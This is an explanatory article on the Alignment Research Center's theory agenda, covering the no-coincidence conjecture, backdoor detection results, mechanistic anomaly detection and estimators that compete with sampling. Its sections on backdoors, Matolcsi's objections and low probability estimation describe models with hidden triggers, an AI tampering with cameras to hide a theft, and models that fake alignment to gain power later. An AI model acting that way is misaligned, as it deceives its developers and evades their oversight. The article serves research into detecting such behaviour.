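Suppose a circuit takes ten bits and outputs 1 for all 1,024 possible inputs. If each output were like a coin toss, this would be 1,024 bits of surprise. Listing the output for every input wouldn't reduce the total, because the list would contain 1,024 coincidences of its own. Now suppose the last gate outputs 1 whenever either of its two wires carries a 1, and one wire carries the first input bit while the other carries its opposite. One of the wires then always carries a 1, which explains all 1,024 outputs. The only remaining surprise is that the second wire carries the opposite of the first. If it could have carried any of the ten inputs or their opposites, that is a 1-in-20 coincidence, or about 4.3 bits.

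This captures fairly well why a short explanation is better than a long list of observations. Christiano and colleagues say it would help people search for good arguments but wouldn't prevent a misleading argument from making an estimator give a wrong estimate. For a real neural network, ARC still described it as an informal framework with many details missing.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

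Searching for a good explanation is only worthwhile if one exists. ARC believes that one always exists for facts like a trained network doing far better on its training data than a random network would. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics in general, that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" always has a reason. One of his examples is the digits of π. Mathematicians came to believe, without a proof, that every digit appears equally often. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if the explanation fell short of a proof.

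ARC formulated a precise version of the no-coincidence principle for circuits in 2023 and published it in 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. This version uses reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit C that scrambles 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

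This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit without any special structure. For n = 10, the circuit scrambles 30 bits, and about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the outputs behave randomly, each has a 1-in-1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The chance that there are none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

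The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π and has these two properties:

- If C has property P, then V accepts C with some advice π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V rejects C whatever such advice it receives.

"Polynomial" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size. ARC suggests building the random circuits from n² layers of gates. Each gate scrambles three bits using a rule chosen at random from the 40,320 possible ones.

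The advice serves as an explanation. A circuit that flips every bit has property P because zeros at the end become ones, and the advice could include this reason. The conjecture implies that short advice is enough for every circuit with property P. V is allowed some mistakes because a circuit's structure may make property P more likely without guaranteeing it. If a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the rest, it has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. Advice that identifies the untouched bits should then be enough for V to accept the circuit, even though most such circuits don't have the property.

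If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that claim. ARC's conjecture is much weaker because V can make mistakes on 1% of random circuits. ARC had also tried a version about circuits that always output 1, but V could succeed by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

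Some unlikely events happen by luck. In Hilton's example, about a thousand possibilities can each be specified in 10 bits, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten should happen by luck. The principle concerns coincidences that are much too unlikely to be explained this way. Neyman reports that small reversible circuits with property P had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments. This evidence is mildly encouraging, but a small circuit has little room for complicated structure.

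ARC's belief in the conjecture is "at least partly load-bearing" for its whole agenda, though by 2025 its researchers hadn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time. In March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proved that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself. This gives sceptics more ways to challenge it, since refuting one of the stronger versions would mean that either the conjecture or the extra assumption is false.

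### From circuits to neural networks

John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, brought the conjecture closer to its intended use. A coincidence is only outrageous if the outputs normally behave as though they were independent. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this is true of a network with random weights. Write σ for the fixed function that the network applies between its layers. They showed that if the network is wide and deep enough and its weights have a suitable scale, its outputs on different inputs are nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

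E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1.

The S-shaped function tanh satisfies this condition, but the popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, one layer of ReLU gives them a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and later layers push it towards 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU's output prevents this. The result relies on an existing approximation for wide networks. The independence is also weaker than in reversible circuits, because the remaining dependence shrinks only polynomially with network size instead of exponentially.

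Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As worded, this property seems too common. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1-in-2ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so a random network should have one such input on average and none about 37% of the time. V could not accept every network with no such input and still reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would make the property rare, so the problem is probably a slip in the wording rather than a flaw in the idea.

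Dunbar and Aaronson were agnostic about whether their version is true. Winer's 2026 overview of ARC's work presents the general principle as an idea that ARC relies on, and reports neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. ARC has said that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

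### When a defender can detect a backdoor

ARC's most complete theorems about detection concern backdoors, hidden triggers that ARC uses as an analogy for a model that behaves well until it sees a sign that it is no longer in training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, appeared at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. It studies a contest between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who tries to detect it. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick the one that is hardest to find.

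How well the defender can do depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. If both sides have unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning, which means working out a function in the class from examples of its behaviour. If computing power is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can sometimes succeed with functions that nobody could efficiently learn. But defence is impossible if the class is rich enough to allow obfuscation, or rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but reveals nothing useful to a reader.

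The impossibility result is a serious problem for ARC because large neural networks can represent very complicated programs and ARC wants methods that work in the worst case. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces obfuscated models. Winer says ARC plans to get around the problem by watching the whole training process and recording each structure as it forms, instead of inspecting only the finished model. This is a sensible response, but ARC has no theorem showing that it would be enough.

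### What ARC has proved and what it hopes for

ARC's theorems in this area mostly describe limits or special cases. They include the results on merging estimates, Neyman's algorithm for circuits and the results on backdoors. Dunbar and Aaronson's result on random networks comes from outside ARC and holds under the approximation they use. None of these theorems explains the behaviour of a trained network.

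The no-coincidence conjecture and its variants are at least precise enough to refute. Even if the conjecture is true, it wouldn't give ARC everything it needs, because it concerns whether a short explanation exists, and that explanation could still be impossibly hard to find.

The rest of the theory is a hope that nobody has yet managed to formalise. It includes a reasonable general estimator, a complete version of surprise accounting and mechanistic anomaly detection. It also includes the most important claim for safety, that developers could find an explanation of a trained language model with a reasonable amount of resources.

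### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. He explained his reasons in three posts later in 2025. ARC supported the project and, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended the posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans.

Matolcsi's greatest worry is that some facts about a network can't be explained by studying the network alone. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and studying the weights won't reveal why the text did. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given, but one that also takes "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a given fact about the data is useless for safety. He saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation may take as given.

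A related problem is deciding where to spend computation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation might waste enormous amounts of computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it gets to anything dangerous. In 2025 ARC hoped that a well-designed loss function would direct the search usefully, but Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write one. He also doubted the no-coincidence principle. ARC's researchers had looked for a simple reason to believe the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about grids of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true, and hadn't found one.

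Christiano answered many of these points after returning to ARC in 2026. ARC had once been willing to accept some purely computational facts as brute facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain all of them. For a chess program facing a known opponent, ARC wants to derive how much losing the queen hurts the program's chances, more accurately than by playing out many games. Only facts about the outside world would count as brute facts, and the method would favor simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that explains it.

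Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer has to decide which details to explain. The explanation would be about as large as the network, perhaps a trillion numbers for a trillion weights, and would describe all the structure the network has learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. This answer is better and more testable than the one ARC had in 2025, but Christiano admits that it makes the task bigger. Another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can completely avoid the problem of brute facts.

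Matolcsi's second post is about false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection. One remedy ARC proposed relied on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If an AI has tampered with two cameras to hide a theft, removing half of its actions might leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defence would lead to an ordinary theft, which both cameras would show. But if the thief is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, removing half of the AI's actions would leave half of the cameras showing a false picture, and the test would flag the honest AI for tampering. ARC had no solution to this problem when Matolcsi wrote the post.

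He also raises a deeper objection, which ARC hasn't really rebutted, about models that only pretend to be aligned. Such a model behaves well in training because this helps it gain power later, and it may eventually turn on its developers for the same reason. In one sense it has acted for its usual reason all along, so it isn't clear that a search for unusual reasons would catch it.

The third post is about low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in samples. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sample prompts. If we presume these properties are independent, all three should occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. But extremely unkind prompts may well be untrue more often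 than others, so the real figure could be far higher. This correlation is a fact about the people writing prompts, so it may not be detectable from the model's weights. ARC answered that its estimates need only reflect what the model itself knows. Matolcsi wrote that after more than a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that meant.

Another of his examples involves a model that behaves well until somebody shows it the prime factors of a particular huge number. Any test distribution written in advance will give the correct factors a negligible probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be close to zero, and training the model to lower it would hardly affect the plan. ARC acknowledged the problem and thought it would need a more sophisticated method.

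Winer now thinks ARC has a reasonable approach to real-world data, though ARC has spent very little time on it. Researchers would learn about the world from samples but analyse the model without assuming that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen. They would treat the two differently because training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nobody has shaped the world's data that way. ARC could then use samples to learn that unkind prompts are often untrue. The approach doesn't help with a trigger that never appears in the samples.

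### Vaintrob's objection and ARC's change of course

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher who came to AI safety from mathematics, thinks heuristic arguments are worth studying but objects to how much ARC builds on them. In ARC's published diagram of its agenda, heuristic explanations support anomaly detection and low probability estimation, which in turn support honest AI and models that stay aligned in new situations. Vaintrob pointed out that everything in the diagram depends on heuristic explanations, and that ARC had only loose arguments for giving them that role. He compared this to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple computational rules like cellular automata, which may be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the foundation of everything.

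Vaintrob wanted ARC to work upwards from examples. For instance, he asked which independence assumptions would describe how an image classifier copes with the random texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no proposal. He thought the most useful mathematics in physics came from people who first noticed regularities in real systems and then found the right formal setting for them.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and didn't claim to have fully rebutted it. He was comfortable defending the search for some mathematical notion of explanation, since future models may use concepts people have no words for, but he was less attached to independence assumptions. In hindsight, he thought ARC had focused too much on specific lists of properties for an estimator, which were the main subject of the 2022 and 2024 papers.

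Hilton also wanted ARC to find concrete cases that would test its intuitions. In 2025 it did so by adopting a narrower goal, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that this is always possible in a certain sense, now guides much of its work. The change addresses part of Vaintrob's complaint, because anyone can compare ARC's estimate of a number with the estimate from sampling.

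ARC's estimators are supposed to work for networks with typical random weights. ARC still has to explain how to handle trained networks, and hopes the estimators will work for them too when given suitable advice about the network's structure. Winer says that many of ARC's ideas about this are "half-baked" and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer expects good toy examples to be a huge win, and says that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag".

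## Tests of ARC's estimates against sampling

ARC wants to beat sampling because sampling can miss rare failures. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They want to train the model until the detector's average is as close to zero as possible, so they need to know that average. If one output in a trillion is catastrophic, the detector would almost certainly return 0 for every output in a sample of a billion.

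A failure that rare can still matter, because its trigger can become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger would hardly ever appear in tests before 2032, but would appear constantly once that year arrived.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center gives an example of how knowledge of a model's structure could help. The detector in the example returns 1 only if an output meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and the detector shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three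 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the claim of independence, to which Matolcsi's objection about correlated conditions applies. ARC expects the structure of real networks to be too complicated for people to follow, so it wants an algorithm to turn explanations into estimates.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can always do at least as well as sampling for the same computation. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. The input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x, and the task is to estimate the average output over all x for a given c. Sampling with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The principle holds that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting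 of the weights has an explanation π not much longer than the list of weights, such that G takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network and

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is sampling's error, averaged over contexts. The context varies the question, so the explanation has to help with one drawn at random from a large number of possible questions. If there were no context, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

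G must also be mechanistic, meaning it never relies on unseen cases resembling the ones it has checked. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people could disagree about whether a method qualifies, but they can still compare its error with that of sampling.

ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for the circuit's average output, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Now suppose the last 90 bits have no effect, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 settings of the first ten. An explanation that identifies the ten relevant bits lets the estimator check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer.

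This example also shows why ARC conjectures only that its estimators can match sampling. With time for just 512 checks, the estimator would check half the settings and assume that the rest split evenly. Its squared error would be about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

An explanation is useful only if it can be found, so a second version of the conjecture includes an algorithm that builds the explanation as the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the computing time needed to make a model, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

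### Dividing by m or by 2³⁰

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, explains the difference between the two kinds of estimate with an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) equals +1 when i has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

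A sampler picks m numbers at random and averages their values of λ. If 520 of 1,000 sampled numbers have an even number of factors, the sum is 40 and the estimate is 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate is zero. Checking a number replaces one unknown term of the sum with a known one and changes nothing else, so after the same 1,000 checks the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimator may also use randomly chosen numbers. It differs from sampling only in that it doesn't extrapolate from the checked numbers to the rest.

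The mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling if its presumptions are right. The average of a billion coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, whereas an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. But the mechanistic estimate can be far off when the presumptions are wrong. If λ were always +1, the mechanistic estimate after 1,000 checks would still be about 0.000001, while sampling would correctly give 1. ARC's answer is that there would then be a reason why λ is always +1, which somebody could give the estimator as advice.

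Mathematicians proved long ago that λ averages out to zero. Winer wrote that the independence of its values was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. He wrote this before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

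The proof establishes how fast the average shrinks. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every δ > 0, the sum of λ(i) up to N is at most some constant times N^(1/2+δ). Apart from the δ, the total of N coin tosses grows at the same rate, so zero is an excellent first guess for the average when N is large. But the proof doesn't show that the values are independent. A sequence that alternates between +1 and −1 has a tiny sum even though each term determines the next. Chowla's conjecture states that neighbouring values of λ, such as λ(i) and λ(i + 1), are uncorrelated on average, and nobody knows how to derive it from the Riemann hypothesis. Winer's remark was therefore too strong. The proof supports the estimator's starting point, but the way the estimator treats unchecked numbers is still a presumption.

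### Rare outputs in small language models

In ARC's first experiments on rare events, which predate the matching sampling principle, a sophisticated form of sampling performed best. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied language models with one to four layers in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). They chose a source of random prompts and an unlikely next word, then tried to estimate how often the model would rank that word first. The probabilities were too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

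ARC compared two ways of estimating how likely a model is to output a rare word. Importance sampling searches for prompts that make the rare word likely, runs the model on those prompts more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this when averaging. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to its internal numbers, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead to the rare word. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

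This was a poor start for the idea of deducing rare behaviour from a model's internals, though activation extrapolation still relies on samples and so isn't a full test of that idea. Importance sampling also has a weakness for safety, because it depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. If nobody can guess the trigger, as with the prime factors in Matolcsi's example, the search will fail and the estimate will be far too low.

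### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's strongest result so far concerns untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average of each output of a network with random weights over normally distributed random inputs. Their method uses the particular network's weights and never runs the network on an input. Earlier theory of random networks mostly averaged over all possible weights, which gives no information about any one network.

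The method, cumulant propagation, keeps a summary of how the numbers in each layer are distributed and updates the summary layer by layer. The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = κ[X]κ[Y] + κ[X, Y],

where κ[X] and κ[Y] are their averages and κ[X, Y] is their covariance. Higher orders continue the pattern with relationships among three or more quantities that the lower orders don't account for. They are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from the familiar bell shape.

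The calculation starts with inputs that each have average 0 and variance 1 and are unrelated to each other. Multiplying by the weights is easy because cumulants follow exact rules. If μ is the list of averages, Σ the table of covariances and W the grid of weights, the new averages are Wμ and the new covariances are WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

The difficult part is the nonlinear function, which in the main experiments is ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With the usual scale of random weights, a number entering the first ReLU has an average of 0 and a variance of about 2. Its output has an average of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68, which can be calculated with simple integrals. The next layer multiplies these averages by its own weights, so each of its neurons gets a different average, and the method carries these differences forward.

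To work out how relationships between neurons change, Wu and colleagues use Hermite expansions, which approximate a function by polynomials chosen to suit a normal distribution. For a number z with average 0 and variance 1, the expansion of ReLU begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

The constant is the average output. The coefficient of z largely determines how ReLU changes a small covariance between two such numbers, which shrinks to about 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its original value. Later terms involve the square, cube and higher powers of the covariance. In a network of width n (n neurons per layer), the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so these terms soon become negligible.

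That shortcut fails for terms that relate a neuron to itself, because a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these terms separately, using expansions of powers of the function, and sometimes track one extra number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

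Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. The computation required rises steeply with K. For example, a full list of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has nearly 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues stored this list as a combination of smaller tables, which reduces the running time by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

For a network n neurons wide, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² steps, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time of order n/ε². In principle, this makes it 1,000 times faster than sampling for a network 1,000 neurons wide, though constant factors can reduce the speedup.

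The theorem requires the weights to be independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, and the error is averaged over such networks. The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows. The nonlinear function must be a polynomial, which ReLU is not, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof. The target squared error must be no larger than about 1/n². For looser targets, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling, up to constant factors. The target must also shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

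The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and took the average of about 17 billion runs as the correct answer. With two hidden layers and width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the gain was mostly 10 to 100 times, and sometimes more. With eight hidden layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants gave worse results than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth makes the error eight times larger for K = 3, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. They think some other method could avoid this problem but don't have one.

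These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The method does less well in running time, because most of that time is spent on small operations that barely add to the count. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

ARC's method did particularly well on rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeds 3 and estimated how often that happens. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method had a typical error below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling would usually give an estimate of zero for events that rare. The method beat every alternative ARC tried down to probabilities of around two in a hundred million.

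They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. They adjusted the small network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two, without drawing any samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One likely reason is that training gives the weights structure, while the guarantees hold only for random weights.

Others had already used much of this method. Wu and colleagues credit Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 explained how to propagate cumulants through MLPs and trained small image classifiers with the second-order version. ARC extended the method to any order, analysed its error and showed that it beats sampling in wide networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this result, which covers untrained networks, to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would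 be to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much more difficult.

### Other random problems

ARC has also matched sampling on some problems that don't involve neural networks. In one, an algorithm gets a list of random directions and must estimate what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every direction on the list. ARC's method takes the listed directions one at a time. After each, it finds the simple polynomial that best approximates the remaining region, and at the end it calculates the final polynomial's average exactly.

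*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson et al., 2026) applies related methods to random logic puzzles and to the permanents of random matrices. ARC's attempts to combine estimates had failed for permanents in 2024, so this is progress, although a random matrix is an easier case than an arbitrary one. None of these problems has learned weights, so none requires explaining learned structure.

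ARC had hoped to prove that its estimators could outperform sampling, not just match it. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of its errors over all N, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. A strictly better estimator might have errors with a finite sum, which would amount to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this was achieved for several problems, including one kind of random logic puzzle, but that it isn't always possible. An internal OpenAI model found and proved the counterexample in a collaboration with ARC, which refutes the stronger conjecture but leaves the matching sampling principle open.

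### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Trained networks are a much harder test, even when they are tiny. In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that it trained on simple tasks. ARC spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a short list of internal numbers using the same weights at each step. The goal is to work out from a model's weights how often it is right.

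The smallest of these models has two internal numbers and ten weights. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always correct and easy to follow. After the first input, the internal numbers are ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), which together record x₀ whether it is positive or negative. After the second input, they are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first internal number minus the second, which equals x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. With inputs 5 and 3, the scores are −2 and 2, so the model correctly picks the second position.

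The trained model does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The model therefore errs only in a thin wedge where x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The wedge takes up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also passes surprise accounting, ARC's stricter test of full understanding.

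Checking every region quickly becomes infeasible because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next model has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for this model. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believes it more or less understands the model.

The third model has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what some of its 16 internal numbers do. One is approximately the largest input before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier inputs are negative. Others use similar maximums that leave out a different input. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that is 99% accurate but has 22 internal numbers. Most of the remaining parts of the trained model have denser connections that ARC couldn't match to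 the handmade one, and the errors from ARC's approximations add up. ARC has no estimate of the trained model's accuracy that competes with sampling and would consider one a major research breakthrough.

ARC invited other researchers to try. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggested making many copies of a model, adding noise to their weights, and measuring a method's average error across the copies. Five months later, when ARC announced a contest about random networks, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

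ARC has made some progress on a different trained network, an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final weights. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work there, because trained weights can make the high-order cumulants important. ARC instead plans to record certain summaries of the network during training and supply them as the explanation. As of November 2025, it knew how to use these summaries only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. Even a full solution would apply to a very limited kind of network.

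The failure on the 432-weight model matters more than the model's small size suggests. A language model can do all of the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete account of a language model would have to include something at least as difficult. However, ARC analysed these models largely by hand and hopes eventually to use an algorithm instead. An algorithm might succeed where people get lost in the details, but ARC hasn't yet demonstrated this on any of the larger models.

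### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026 ARC opened its problem about random MLPs to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's own methods break down in deep networks and that ARC is very confident others could improve on them. Entrants wrote programs that take a network's weights and estimate its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

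AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program by its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with a lower limit on that share so that very cheap, inaccurate programs couldn't win. A final run on new networks would decide the Phase 2 prizes, to penalise programs tuned to the public examples. After a warm-up round, the contest had two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
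|---|---|---|
| Width of network | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

In both phases, the compute budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. ARC set aside part of the prize money for good ideas, regardless of score. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. The guidelines favour mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and opaque code optimised by language models.

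ARC nevertheless encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to see how far the models could get on a research problem with a clear score. Some entrants relied on them almost completely. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a one-person entry, ranked about tenth in September, for which Claude wrote all the code and the entrant chose the directions and ran the experiments.

Phase 1 went against ARC's expectation. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". Many were much more sophisticated than plain sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of entrants' reports, describes programs that spread about 66,000 inputs as evenly as possible in all directions and pair each input with its opposite, so that some errors cancel. One team found that plain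 random inputs gave more than twice the squared error of a carefully spread set. The programs also saved computation by skipping neurons that almost always output zero.

The same team, Puffi, also submitted a mechanistic entry. It improved on ARC's method by approximating the fourth-order cumulants with little compute, which reduced the error in the last layer by 77% compared with ARC's third-order version. But the error was still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks. "We do not do great with this submission", the team wrote in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. Their higher-scoring entry combined the two approaches by sampling the network, then correcting the result with an approximate calculation of the averages at the ninth layer. This correction reduced the error by about a further 18%.

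The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with the stated aim of making methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which under ARC's conjectured formula makes the error of a third-order method about 500 times smaller. Phase 2 therefore tested which methods work best on networks whose shape suits ARC's approach. No published mechanistic method had matched good sampling on the narrower, deeper networks of Phase 1.

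On the new shape, mechanistic methods did far better. 504aldo's entry used third-order cumulant propagation and scored about 200 times better than the entrant's figure for pure sampling. ARC's published version would have needed 3.7 times the allowed budget, while 504aldo's final version used about a quarter of the budget. Much of the improvement in accuracy came from approximating part of the fourth-order information as a multiple of the covariances. Nobody had a confirmed explanation of why this works, and the entrant fitted the multiples to eight sample networks, so the entry is a little less purely deductive than ARC would like. However, it uses no sampling to estimate a new network.

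These were public scores from the middle of the phase, and 504aldo didn't know how the leading programs worked. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. It is unclear which entries won or whether they avoided sampling. ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithms, so neither its failure in Phase 1 nor a win for sampling in Phase 2 would refute it. Such results would still count against the prediction, since the entrants had strong incentives to find something better. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence to collect their prizes, which will let others check how much sampling the programs do.

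## Singular learning theory and what Timaeus added to it

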